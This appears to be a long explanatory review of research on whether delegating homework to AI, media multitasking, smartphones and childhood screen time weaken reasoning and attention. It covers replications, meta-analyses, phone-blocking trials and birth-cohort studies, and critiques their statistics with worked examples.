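The entrance exams come closest to testing reasoning. A mathematics question in the Gaokao may combine algebra, geometry and functions without telling the pupil which method to use, and Strömberg and colleagues treat the results as a measure of general skills. But the pupil also needs to have learned the geometry to answer such a question, so a low mark could come from a gap in knowledge, weaker reasoning, or both.

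Much of the evidence fits a gap in knowledge rather than a decline in reasoning. Losses in the entrance exams were larger for pupils who had used AI for more of the syllabus. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, which would be surprising if AI had damaged their ability to learn. The gap between never-users and pupils who said they had started using AI in October 2022 was smaller in 2025 than in 2023, but it should have widened if AI steadily wore down their reasoning.

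Exam marks fell by 27 per cent on average in the social sciences, by 22 per cent in mathematics and the natural sciences, and by 17 per cent in English. These differences fit less well with the idea that pupils failed to learn what they delegated. If that were the whole explanation, mathematics and English should have suffered most, because 66 per cent of pupils reported using AI for mathematics and 55 per cent for English, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for other subjects.

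The harm may spread from subjects in which pupils delegate work to AI to other subjects, as the long-term claim requires. Pupils who get used to quick answers might also make less effort in every subject, or something else in their lives might have lowered all their marks at once. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot can do a whole politics assignment but only part of a mathematics one. The survey asked which subjects pupils used AI for, so the researchers could check whether those who used it only for mathematics also fell behind in politics.

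Strömberg and colleagues also suggest a link with cognitive endurance, which practice improved in the Lucknow trial. They base this on the gradual fall in exam marks, which they also attribute to pupils needing time to learn how to use the tools. Marks for each question would help to separate the two explanations, because if pupils had lost endurance, users should fall further behind non-users towards the end of an exam.

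The ALEKS records cannot show a general decline in reasoning, because Rismanchian and colleagues compare word problems with graph problems, and a decline that made students equally worse at both would cancel out. Their result concerns what students know about word problems.

Missing knowledge could still weaken general ability, because each extra year of compulsory schooling appears to raise intelligence scores by about 0.14 SD. If two years of delegated homework set a pupil back by a whole year of school, and the gain from schooling is general, the pupil would end up about 0.14 SD lower in intelligence, a sixth of the loss in mathematics marks. That loss would be too small to show in exam results, but an intelligence test given to about 800 users and 800 non-users would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The Chinese county had some 5,000 pupils who said they had never used AI.

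## Do interruptions and media multitasking weaken control of attention, and does cutting back restore it?

A pupil who copies her homework from a chatbot misses practice in thinking. Suppose her brother does all his own homework, but with a phone beside him that lights up every few minutes. If his control of attention suffers, overload is a likelier cause than lost practice. The interruptions may only make him work badly while they last, in which case he will be fine once he puts the phone away. But years of them may also have weakened his concentration even when nothing interrupts him.

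Most of the research concerns media multitasking, which means using several media at once or switching between them quickly. In *Media-multitasking and attentional control*, Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues (2026) report a broad consensus that it hurts performance on the main task at the time, but they find no robust answer on whether it has lasting effects on attention.

### What an interruption costs at the time

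People have a limited amount of attention at any moment, and two tasks use it up faster than one (Beuckels, Ye et al., 2021, *Media Multitasking*). When both tasks need thought, people mostly alternate between them. A student who chats while reading, for example, switches between the two every few seconds.

Each change of task takes time. In a common test, people see a number next to a letter, such as "7 K", just after a cue that tells them which one matters. If the cue is "number", they press a key to show whether the number is odd or even. If it is "letter", they show whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant. The cue sometimes stays the same from one trial to the next and sometimes changes. Psychologists then calculate:

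switch cost = average response time when the task has changed − average response time when it has stayed the same

Someone who takes 900 milliseconds to respond after switching tasks and 700 otherwise has a switch cost of 200 milliseconds. That delay is trivial on its own, but real interruptions also make people lose their place. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* (2025) cites an experiment in which interruptions of only 2.8 seconds led people to make more mistakes on a multi-step task.

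Part of a person's attention can also stay with the previous task, which Leroy (2009) called "attention residue" in *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?*. In her experiments, people who had to leave a task unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about it and did worse on the next one. A worker who glances at a worrying email and returns to a spreadsheet may therefore lose much more than the few seconds spent looking at the email.

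Abrahamse and colleagues compare control of attention to lifting weights, in which strength means both how much a person can lift and for how long. People can concentrate intensely for a short time or less intensely for longer. They also weigh the effort against whatever else they could be doing, as the expected value of control theory holds. A phone full of messages makes an hour of algebra seem less worth the effort, because there is always something more enjoyable to do.

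These costs affect people who have never multitasked before, so they are not evidence of damage. Some researchers have proposed that frequent switching might even train people to switch better. To find a lasting effect, researchers have to test heavy and light multitaskers with no interruptions other than those built into the test.

### The Stanford experiments

Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, were the first to do this. They gave students a questionnaire about 12 kinds of media, including television, music, texting and print. For each one, students said how many hours a week they used it and how often they used each of the others at the same time. "Never" counted as 0, "sometimes" as 0.33, "often" as 0.67 and "almost always" as 1. The answers give a media multitasking index:

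index = (companion score for each medium × weekly hours with that medium, added up) ÷ total weekly hours with all media

Suppose a student watches television for ten hours a week, almost always texting (1) and often browsing the web (0.67) while she watches. She also reads for ten hours, sometimes with music (0.33). Her index is (1.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 10) ÷ 20 = 1. This is an odd measure of exposure because it reflects how much she combines media in an average hour of use, not how many hours she spends. If she cut both activities to one hour a week, her index would still be 1.

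The average index was 4.38, with a standard deviation of 1.52. Ophir and colleagues compared students at least one standard deviation above the average (about 5.9 or more) with those at least one below it (about 2.9 or less). Comparing extremes makes a difference easier to find but also makes the link look stronger than it is among students in general.

Their best-known experiment is the filter task, which 19 heavy and 22 light multitaskers did. A set of red and blue bars appeared for a tenth of a second. After a blank screen lasting nine tenths of a second, the bars came back, and in half of the trials one red bar had turned to a different angle. The students had to say whether a red bar had changed and ignore the blue ones. There were between two and eight red bars and up to six blue ones. Researchers score the task with an estimate of how many red bars a person held in working memory:

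K = S × (H − F)

S is the number of red bars, H is the hit rate (the share of real changes the person noticed) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of unchanged trials in which the person reported a change). Subtracting F removes the benefit of guessing. Someone who always answers "changed" has H = 1 and F = 1, so K is 0.

Suppose a student sees two red bars and no blue ones. She notices 9 of 10 changes and raises 1 false alarm in 10 unchanged trials:

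K = 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6

With six blue bars added, she notices 8 changes and raises 2 false alarms:

K = 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2

The red bars are no harder to remember than before, so the drop of 0.4 suggests that she stored some of the blue ones too. With ten changed and ten unchanged trials for each combination of bars, one different answer moves K by 0.2. One student's score is very rough, so the comparison relies on averages over small groups.

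Light multitaskers scored about the same no matter how many blue bars appeared, while heavy multitaskers scored lower as the number of bars rose, an effect of 0.68 SD. The groups did not differ when there were no blue bars, so heavy multitaskers seemed to have normal working memory but trouble keeping out distractions.

Heavy multitaskers also did worse on three other tests, with 15 students in each group. In one, students watched a stream of letters for a red X that followed a red A. Heavy multitaskers were slower by 1.19 SD, but only when there were white letters to ignore in between. In another, students had to spot a letter that matched the one two or three places earlier, and heavy multitaskers' false alarms rose more steeply as the task got harder. Heavy multitaskers also had a larger switch cost in the number-and-letter test, by 0.96 SD, which is surprising because they have the most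 practice at switching. But the groups did not differ in a test of inhibition, in which students had to stop a key press already under way.

Ophir and colleagues measured everyone once, so they could not tell whether multitasking had caused the difference. Stanford News (2009) reported that the researchers were still studying whether heavy multitaskers were born less able to concentrate or were damaging their own control. One researcher described the result to National Geographic as a "difference in orientation", with heavy multitaskers responding more to their surroundings, which could help a driver when a child runs into the road. People may also still be able to concentrate but choose to let themselves be distracted.

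### Repeating the experiments

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), in a paper also called *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, reran the experiments with the original test programs. They tested the seven results that mattered most to the Stanford conclusion, once with 23 students in Indonesia and once with 30 in the Netherlands. If the original effects were as large as reported, about 11 of the 14 tests should have succeeded, but five did, and only two of those gave convincing evidence.

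Neither replication reproduced the Stanford result on the filter task. In Indonesia, the distracting blue bars hurt light multitaskers slightly more than heavy ones, and the data were about seven times more likely if the Stanford effect did not exist than if it did. The Indonesian heavy multitaskers scored lower overall, but they did so both with and without the blue bars, so poor filtering can't be the reason.

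Even so, heavy multitaskers did worse in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by an average of about 0.55 SD, compared with 0.95 SD in the original. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people took all the tests in each country. If the heavy group happened to include some less attentive students, it would do worse on every test. The samples could also be very small. In the letter test in the Netherlands, ten people apparently misunderstood the instructions, which left only six light multitaskers.

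The replications were also too small to rule out a modest effect. Their good chance of detecting an effect was calculated for one as large as Stanford's, and first reports often overestimate an effect's size. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein therefore combined 39 results from their own and earlier work. Heavy multitaskers were more distractible in 25 results, light multitaskers were more distractible in 11, and three showed no difference. The average difference was 0.17 SD.

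Many of the small studies among the 39 found large effects in the expected direction, but few found no effect or the opposite one. Chance should produce both, so researchers or journals had probably left some disappointing results unpublished. When Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein corrected for this by adding estimates of the missing results, the average effect fell to 0.07 SD. When they instead estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, it fell to 0.001 SD. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. Even if the uncorrected 0.17 SD is right, they calculate that a study would need 428 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Each group would be about ten times the size of the whole Stanford filter experiment.

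Wiradhany, van Vugt and Nieuwenstein (2019), in *Media multitasking, mind-wandering, and distractibility*, later gave the filter task to a much larger sample of 261 people. The correlation between multitasking and poor performance was 0.02, compared with 0.58 for the Stanford students.

### Questionnaires and laboratory tests

Parry and le Roux (2021), in *“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On*, combined 118 results from 46 studies, including questionnaires in which people rate their own attention and self-control. Kong, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Control in Adolescents and Young Adults with Media Multitasking Experience*, also combined 118 results, from 43 studies with 5,194 people, and searched both Chinese and English databases. Parry and le Roux report correlations, which the formula d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) roughly converts into differences between groups. On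 that scale, the two meta-analyses agree closely. The table gives the disadvantage of heavy multitaskers in SD.

| Meta-analysis | Laboratory tests | Laboratory tests, corrected for missing studies | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein | 0.17 | 0.07 or 0.00 | not included |
| Parry and le Roux | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Kong, Meng and colleagues | 0.16 | not reported separately | 0.47 |

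The three analyses share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the gap between the columns is large. Heavy multitaskers describe themselves as more distractible and impulsive, but they do little or no worse on tests. This may be because questionnaires cover how people usually behave, while tests measure how well they do when trying their best for a few minutes.

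Working memory is the exception. Parry and le Roux found a correlation of 0.18 in laboratory tests of it, with no clear sign of missing studies. But the largest correlations come mostly from very small samples. In the five samples with more than 150 people, the correlations range from 0.02 to 0.19 and average about 0.10. A correlation that size means multitasking accounts for 1 per cent of the variation between people in working memory, and it doesn't show which causes which.

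The meta-analyses seem to disagree about inhibition. Kong, Meng and colleagues report a disadvantage of 0.31 SD, the largest for any ability, while Parry and le Roux found a correlation of only 0.05 in laboratory tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the difference probably arises because Kong, Meng and colleagues combined tests with questionnaires about impulsiveness, where Parry and le Roux also found a clear correlation of 0.21. Neither analysis found a reliable disadvantage in switching.

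Kong, Meng and colleagues call their average of 0.23 SD "moderate", though on the scale they cite, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. A digest of their study on EdCentral reports a larger disadvantage for adolescents (0.39 SD) than for young adults (0.20 SD). The difference between the two groups is not statistically reliable, though adolescents may well be more vulnerable.

### A silent phone on the desk

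Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Drain*, made the bolder claim that a phone can use up attention even when it does nothing. In their first experiment, people silenced their phones and were randomly assigned to leave them on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. On tests of working memory and a version of Raven's Matrices, those whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. Ward and colleagues argued that the effort of not thinking about the phone takes up some of a person's mental capacity.

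Later experiments gave mixed results. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* lists some that found the effect, some that did not, and one in which the phone's presence helped. According to Žnidarič and colleagues, recent meta-analyses found the effect very sensitive to publication bias and often indistinguishable from zero. They had no reason to play down this harm, since their review set out to collect harms.

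If the effect is real, it is momentary. People whose phones were in another room had owned and used them just as long as the others, and they did better because of where the phone was that day. The experiment is therefore not evidence that owning a phone weakens reasoning, even though Raven's is a test of general capacity.

### Following adolescents over time

Few studies have tested whether media multitasking comes before attention problems. In *The relationship between media multitasking and attention problems in adolescents*, Baumgartner, van der Schuur and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,390 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 16 in two studies. Pupils in each study reported on their multitasking and attention three times, either three or six months apart. At the start, the correlation between multitasking and attention problems was about 0.25 in both studies.

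The repeated surveys let the researchers separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within the same pupil. A boy who always multitasks more than his classmates and always concentrates worse adds to the correlation of 0.25 without showing that one causes the other. It would be better evidence if his concentration got worse after a term in which he multitasked more than usual. Baumgartner and colleagues found signs of such an effect only among the younger adolescents.

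That result deserves some weight because younger children are still developing control of their attention. But the pupils rated their own attention, and the laboratory tests suggest that self-ratings can change without a change in ability. A teenager whose parents complain about his phone may also start to notice lapses he used to ignore. Studies of children's total screen time are larger and often longer, but they measure hours of use rather than interruptions.

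### Short videos

Short-video apps such as TikTok may be a stronger test of overload than television with a laptop, because they change the subject every few seconds and show clips selected to keep the viewer watching. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of short videos, cognition and mental health, with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and inhibition (−0.41). These correlations are much stronger than those for multitasking in general.

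Most of this evidence is cross-sectional, so it can't rule out that people who already struggle to follow a long film prefer short clips. Some of the association may also come from how researchers measure use. Questionnaires on short-video "addiction" include questions about whether people find it hard to stop watching. Anyone with poor self-control is likely to answer yes, so the questionnaires partly measure the outcome they are supposed to explain.

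*Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems with an experiment. Sixty people did a task in which they had to remember to do something later, took a break with TikTok, Twitter, YouTube or nothing, and then went back to the task. Only the TikTok group got worse. Watching short clips seems to have displaced what people meant to do, as attention residue would predict, but the experiment measured only immediate effects, so it can't show a lasting loss of the ability to remember.

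### Two weeks without mobile internet

If constant connection weakens attention, reducing it should help, but some trials of this did not measure attention. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people gave up their phones for a week, used them an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Both changes increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, and four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among people who had only cut down.

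Other studies relied only on people's own reports of their attention. In *Mind over Matter*, students who took an online programme to reduce phone distraction reported being significantly less distracted afterwards, while the fall in the control group was not significant. This is weaker evidence for the programme than it seems, because a change can just reach significance in one group and just miss it in another when the groups hardly differ. The students also knew what the programme was for, which may have affected their answers.

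In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger trial. They recruited 467 people for a month and used an app to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. One group had the block in the first two weeks and the other in the last two, so the second group served as a comparison while it waited. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer.

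Besides asking about mood and well-being, Castelo and colleagues gave people a computer task that measures sustained attention, the ability to keep concentrating on something monotonous. Performance improved with the block, and they compare the gain to the decline over ten years of ageing. The gain is modest, because attention changes slowly in adulthood, but good intentions influence a test less easily than a questionnaire.

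The best-known figure from the trial is that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, mental health, well-being or attention. It proves little. If a person's score on each outcome were equally likely to go up or down by chance, and the three were unrelated, the share who improved on at least one would be:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5 per cent

The comparison with the waiting group is much better evidence.

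Many participants did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, which makes the average effect hard to interpret. If the block improves attention by 0.4 SD but only half the group keeps it on, the group as a whole improves by about 0.2 SD. Looking only at those who kept it on doesn't solve the problem, because they were not chosen at random and probably had more self-control to begin with. Dropouts cause a similar problem, because people who can't bear the block are more likely to leave, and those who remain make it look easier and more helpful than it is.

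It is also unclear what helped. People with the block spent more time with others in person, exercising and outdoors, and Castelo and colleagues estimate that these changes explain part of the benefit. The block did not stop text messages, so some interruptions remained. Someone who walked for an hour instead of scrolling may have been more alert because of the walk.

### Phone bans in schools

School phone bans affect far more people than any trial of volunteers, and pupils can't easily opt out. Beland and Murphy (2016), in *Ill Communication*, compared exam results at 91 English schools before and after they banned phones. Results at age 16 rose by about 0.06 SD overall and about 0.14 SD among the weakest pupils, but the strongest gained nothing. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) studied Swedish secondary schools in the same way and found no effect on marks. Either result could be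 misleading, because schools choose when to introduce a ban and may also tighten discipline in other ways.

Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) avoided this problem in *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*. They randomly assigned almost 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges to classes that either collected phones at the start or didn't. Collecting phones raised marks by 0.086 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker students. The students were older than schoolchildren, but the trial was large enough to make such a small effect believable.

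All of these studies measured marks, which can improve even if a student's ability to concentrate hasn't changed, because a student who can't look at a phone in class hears more of the lesson and learns more. To find out whether a ban restores attention, researchers would have to test pupils away from school with their phones beside them. A ban may also leave most of pupils' phone use in place. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools with strict and relaxed phone rules and found no evidence that pupils at the strict schools used their phones less overall or had better mental well-being.

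### What a quick recovery would mean

If two weeks of blocked internet can improve attention, at least part of the problem is not permanent. The cause may have been tiredness, stress or a habit of checking the phone that faded when checking became pointless. *Short-term mindfulness intervention reduces the negative attentional effects associated with heavy media multitasking* (Gorman and Green, 2016) found that a brief breathing exercise improved attention in 42 students and helped heavy multitaskers most, though the gains were short-lived. Such a short exercise is unlikely to rebuild a damaged ability, so the heavy multitaskers probably had more ability than they were using.

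A quick recovery doesn't rule out lasting harm, though. Suppose a woman scores 50 on an attention test, then 53 after a fortnight without mobile internet. If she would have scored 60 had she never owned a smartphone, she has regained three of the ten points she lost, and the trial can't show whether the other seven would eventually come back. But nobody knows what she would have scored without a smartphone. She might equally have scored 50 all her life, and gained three points because anyone does a little better after two restful weeks.

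Researchers could separate these possibilities by blocking the internet for both heavy and light users. If phones had weakened the heavy users' attention and the damage was reversible, the heavy users should start behind and catch up. If both groups improved equally, the remaining gap could reflect permanent harm or a difference that existed before either group had phones. Only measurements taken before people got their first phone could distinguish the two. Trials with adults also can't show whether phones keep children from developing control of attention.

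## What do studies that follow people for years show?

To study whether digital habits slow children's cognitive development, researchers use birth cohorts, groups of children whom they recruit around birth and revisit every year or two. Some cohorts include tens of thousands of families, far more than any trial of AI assistants or phone blocking. But parents decide how much their children watch, so children who watch more may also differ in other ways that affect their development, and a larger sample doesn't remove this bias.

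### Does the screen or the difficulty come first?

Toddlers who watch more television tend to do worse on tests of development. Television may be holding them back, but their difficulties may also lead them to watch more. A toddler who speaks little and cries easily is hard to entertain, so a tired parent may put on a cartoon. Researchers call this second explanation reverse causation.

Madigan, Browne and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two in *Association Between Screen Time and Children’s Performance on a Developmental Screening Test*, which followed 2,441 children in Calgary, Canada. When the children were two, three and five, their mothers reported the children's weekly screen hours and filled in a questionnaire on 30 skills in communication, movement, problem solving and dealing with people.

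Like the Dutch surveys of multitasking, the analysis compares each child with his or her own usual level:

deviation = figure at this age − the child's usual level, after allowing for the average at that age

later test deviation = a × earlier test deviation + b × earlier screen deviation

Suppose a girl usually watches about as much as other children, but at age two she watches seven hours a week more. If b is negative, her test score at three should fall below her own usual level. Her parents' schooling and her genes can't explain the fall, because they were the same at both ages and are already part of her usual level. The researchers also run the calculation in reverse to see whether a poor score comes before extra viewing.

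Madigan and colleagues found that children who watched more than their usual amount at one age had lower scores at the next (b = −0.06 from age two to three and −0.08 from three to five). They found no link between lower scores and more viewing later. The effect is tiny: a child whose viewing at three was one standard deviation above her usual level would score at most 0.44 points lower at five on a 60-point scale, and changing one answer from "yes" to "sometimes" moves the score by a whole point.

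Comparing a child with her own past controls only for factors that stay the same. If her parents separate or her mother becomes depressed, she may watch more television and develop more slowly in the same year. The mothers also reported both the viewing hours and the development scores, so a mother's low mood might affect both reports.

Yamamoto, Mezawa and colleagues (2023), in *Screen Time and Developmental Performance Among Children at 1-3 Years of Age*, repeated the analysis with 57,980 Japanese children, counting only television and DVDs. Their estimates were close to the Canadian ones, at −0.05 from age one to two and −0.08 from two to three. The large sample also let them look at each kind of skill separately, where the direction of the effect was less clear. From age two to three, the estimate for television predicting weaker communication was only −0.02, while the estimate for weaker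 communication predicting more television was −0.06. The evidence that poor development came before extra viewing was also clearer when mothers were under psychological strain, as one would expect if some of them used the television to get through the day.

The largest estimate in the Japanese data was −0.12, for social and self-care skills at age three. The estimate for problem solving, the skill on the questionnaire closest to reasoning, was −0.01 at both ages.

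### Tests of executive control

Developmental questionnaires measure executive control poorly, and few cohorts have tested it directly. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a review of 27 studies of young children, found only six that examined thinking skills or executive function. In one, Chinese children whose screen viewing rose between six months and six years had lower intelligence and working-memory scores at six than children whose viewing stayed low. In a British cohort, screen exposure before 18 months predicted weaker inhibition at age three but not weaker executive function overall.

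Some studies link early screen time to weaker executive control many years later. Holcombe (2023), in *Your child's academic success may be impacted by their screen time*, reports a study in which children who had more screen time as infants had poorer executive function at nine. Omnicuris, a medical education platform, summarises research on a Singapore cohort that linked more screen viewing at ages one and six to weaker working memory at ten and a half. Both studies measured executive control only at the end, since one-year-olds cannot take tests such as the Stroop task. The results therefore do not show whether screen time set a child back or whether the child would have scored the same without it.

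*Is the Association Between Early Childhood Screen Media Use and Effortful Control* is one of the few studies with repeated measurements. During the Covid pandemic, the researchers measured children's screen time and effortful control, the ability to hold back an impulse and stay with a task, at ages three and a half and four and a half. More screen time at the first age predicted lower control at the second (−0.10), while lower control did not predict more screen time. This pattern supports the idea that screens do some harm. But estimating a child's usual level takes at least three measurements, and this analysis has two. The −0.10 may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between families, and parents with less education did report more screen time.

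*Physical activity, sedentary behavior, and cognitive function in children and adolescents* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies, covering 6,922 children under six, which found no significant overall link between hours of screen time and executive function. What the children watched and whether they took an active part seemed to matter more.

### What family background explains

Children who watch a lot of television differ from other children in ways that affect test scores, such as their parents' education and income. *Associations of screen use with cognitive development in early childhood* (Yang, Saïd and colleagues, 2023) shows how much results depend on accounting for these differences. The parents of 13,763 French children reported their children's screen use at ages two, three and a half, and five and a half. They also filled in a questionnaire on general development. When the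 children were three and a half, a trained interviewer tested their reasoning by showing them a row of four pictures and asking which one a fifth picture belonged with.

The scores are scaled like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the difference in score associated with one more hour of screen time a day at age three and a half.

| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for family and birth | Also adjusted for sleep, play and other habits |
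|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at 3½ | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General development at 3½ | −1.84 | −1.04 | −0.67 |
| General development at 5½ | −1.37 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The link with development two years later disappears. (The article's text gives −0.31 for the last figure in the table, but that isn't reliably different from zero either.) The link with reasoning scores changes sign, to a gain of 0.39 points. That gain is too small to matter to any child, but it counts against the idea that screens weaken reasoning at this age, because an interviewer gave the test and the scores didn't depend on parents' opinions.

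Adjustment can also remove real harm from the estimate. If television makes children sleep less and poor sleep slows their development, adjusting for sleep hides part of television's effect. That matters little here, because adjusting for family background and the child's earlier score had already reduced the link from −1.37 to −0.06 before the researchers added sleep and play. But adjusting for the earlier score leaves out any harm done before age three and a half.

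The link with mealtime television held up better. After every adjustment, children whose families had the television on during meals at age two scored 1.67 points lower on vocabulary at that age and 0.82 points lower on general development at three and a half. By five and a half, the difference was no longer reliable. Background television probably drowns out some of the conversation that small children learn words from, whether or not they are watching.

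In *The social stratification of early TV consumption*, Kühhirt and Klein (2018) looked at the weekly television hours of children in Scotland between the ages of two and four. Children of less educated parents watched more, and the gap grew as the children got older. At age five, they found no substantive link between television and reasoning or spoken language, and only small links with behaviour. They published the work in 2020 as *Parental education, television exposure, and children's early cognitive, language and behavioral development*. Žnidarič and colleagues likewise report that family circumstances often alter such links.

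*Screen Use and Children's Language Development From Ages 5 to 7 Years* (Yang, Furnes and colleagues, 2026) reports on 747 Norwegian children whose vocabulary and grammar were tested every year from age five to seven. Children who already owned a digital device at the start scored 5.13 points lower in vocabulary than those who didn't. But most measures of screen use, including the children's own hours, had no link with how fast their language grew over the next two years. The exception was the main parent's smartphone use. For each extra hour a day, the child's vocabulary grew 0.42 points a year more slowly. A parent looking at a phone talks less, so this may be another case of lost conversation, though it was one of several links the researchers tested.

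### Games and social media from nine to twelve

Older children choose more of what they do on screens, and the type of activity starts to matter. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study has followed thousands of American children from age nine or ten. *The impact of digital media on children's intelligence* (Sauce, Liebherr and colleagues, 2022) used its data to compare watching videos, socialising online and playing video games. The sample had 9,855 children at the start, with test results for about half of them two years later. The measure of intelligence combined five tasks, including vocabulary, remembering a list of words, and a test of inhibition in which the child must ignore distracting arrows.

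Sauce and colleagues adjusted for family circumstances and, unusually, for a genetic score, which adds up many small genetic differences associated with performance on cognitive tests. At the start, gaming on its own was associated with slightly lower intelligence (−0.07), which is all a cross-sectional study would have found. Over the next two years, however, the children who had played more gained more, by an estimated 2.55 IQ points for each extra standard deviation of gaming. Online socialising had no reliable effect.

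The figure of 2.55 is probably too high. Sauce and colleagues get it by multiplying the coefficient in their model, 0.17, by 15, the standard deviation of IQ scores. But a standardised effect on a change is normally measured against the spread of the changes, and children's gains over two years differ from one another much less than their scores do. If scores at the two ages had a correlation of 0.9, the calculation would be:

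spread of changes = √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.45 SD

gain = 0.17 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 1.1 IQ points

Even a gain of about one point would be meaningful, since the children's average score rose by only 3.64 points in the same period, but its cause is uncertain. Watching videos also appeared to raise intelligence, by 1.8 points, but that effect was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for parents' education alone instead of a broader measure of family circumstances. The gaming effect remained significant after that change, but not in a comparison of siblings, who share a home and half their genes. That analysis covered only about 400 families and could easily have missed a small effect. Short, narrow brain-training programs, which resemble simple video games, have produced almost no general gains in controlled trials.

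Video games are still a useful test case. They count as screen time, but the player has to plan, remember and react, so they are unlikely to work like an assistant that gives the answers. A screen-time total that combines gaming and cartoons is a poor measure of how much thinking a child does.

Social media looks worse in later analyses of the same study. In *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, Nagata, Wong and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,528 children into three groups: those who used little or no social media for two years, those whose use started low and rose, and those whose use started high and rose further. The children heard a list of 15 words five times and recalled as many as they could each time, for a maximum score of 75. After adjusting for earlier scores, family income, attention problems and other screen use, children whose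 use started low and rose recalled 1.38 fewer words than those who used little or none, and children whose use started high and rose further recalled 1.90 fewer.

An earlier analysis by Nagata and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests of reading, memory and language. It covered 6,554 participants, according to HealthDay's *Increasing social media use in early teen years tied to cognitive performance* (2025). epocrates' *Social media use in early adolescence linked to small but significant declines* (2025) puts the gaps at one to two points for children whose social media use reached about an hour a day by age 13, and up to four to five points for those who reached three hours or more.

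The researchers adjusted for earlier scores, so these gaps don't just reflect earlier differences in ability. But the groups are based on social media use over the same two years in which the scores changed. A girl who starts to struggle at school may turn to her phone, which would produce the same pattern. Sauce and colleagues tested whether social media use at the start predicted later change, so the supposed cause came first, and they found no reliable effect. However, they measured intelligence as a whole, and social media may impair memory for words without affecting a broader measure.

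In *Causal effects of physical activity and screen time on childhood intelligence*, Feng, Wan and Zhang (2025) used Mendelian randomisation to try to avoid both confounding by family background and reverse causation. The method tests whether people with gene variants linked to more leisure screen time also have lower childhood IQ. A child's difficulties can't have produced the variants, which are inherited. Feng and colleagues conclude that leisure screen time lowers childhood IQ. But the method fails if the variants also affect intelligence by some other route. That is a serious worry here, because in the ABCD data, children whose genetic scores predicted better cognitive performance also spent less time on every kind of screen.

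### When cable television or a computer arrives

Cable television reached Norway's municipalities at different times, for reasons that had little to do with the families living there. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) used these differences to study children who grew up with more or less commercial television. Boys with more exposure had lower cognitive ability as young men and were less likely to finish high school. The researchers think light entertainment replaced more demanding activities. The effects seemed to be largest for boys from educated families, perhaps because they had more such activities to give up.

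Home computers had mixed effects in Romania, where the government gave low-income families vouchers to help buy them. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2011) compared families just poor enough to get a voucher with otherwise similar families just above the income limit. Children in the voucher families got lower marks at school but had better computer skills, and there was some evidence that they did better on Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test. The lower marks therefore may not mean that computers weakened their reasoning.

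### Adults who use their skills, and adults who use technology

One long-term study bears directly on the effects of disuse. Germany extended an international survey of adult skills by retesting a representative sample of adults in literacy and numeracy three and a half years after their first test. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) compared the two results to see how each person's skills had changed. They corrected for luck, since someone who guesses well on the first test will tend to score lower on the second.

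On average, literacy and numeracy rose until people were in their forties, after which literacy fell slightly and numeracy fell more. The losses occurred only among people who used the skills less than average. People with white-collar jobs or more education who used the skills a lot kept improving past their forties. This long-term evidence resembles "use it or lose it" among working adults, the people the delegation argument is mostly about.

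Whether the result applies to delegation depends on what counts as use. The survey asks how often people do things such as calculate a budget, and its numeracy activities include using a calculator, so an accountant who does all her sums in a spreadsheet may count as a frequent user of numeracy. If so, the result fits the idea that people keep their numeracy by working with numbers, even when a machine does the arithmetic. Reverse causation is possible here too, since people who find figures harder than they used to may leave them to colleagues. Literacy and numeracy are also learned skills, though broad ones, so a decline in them would not establish a loss of working memory or inhibition.

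In old age, the evidence on digital technology points towards benefit. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies with more than 400,000 adults, whose average age at the start was about 69. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe it as the largest relevant meta-analysis. People who used technology such as computers, smartphones and the internet had only 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and for users:

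0.25 × 0.42 = 0.105, or about 9.5 impaired people in 100

In studies that tracked cognitive decline over time, older people who used digital technology had a 26 per cent lower rate of decline. This result held after adjustment for education, income and health. Benge and Scullin see it as evidence against "digital dementia" and suggest that technology may build a "technological reserve" by giving older people new things to learn and keeping them in touch with others.

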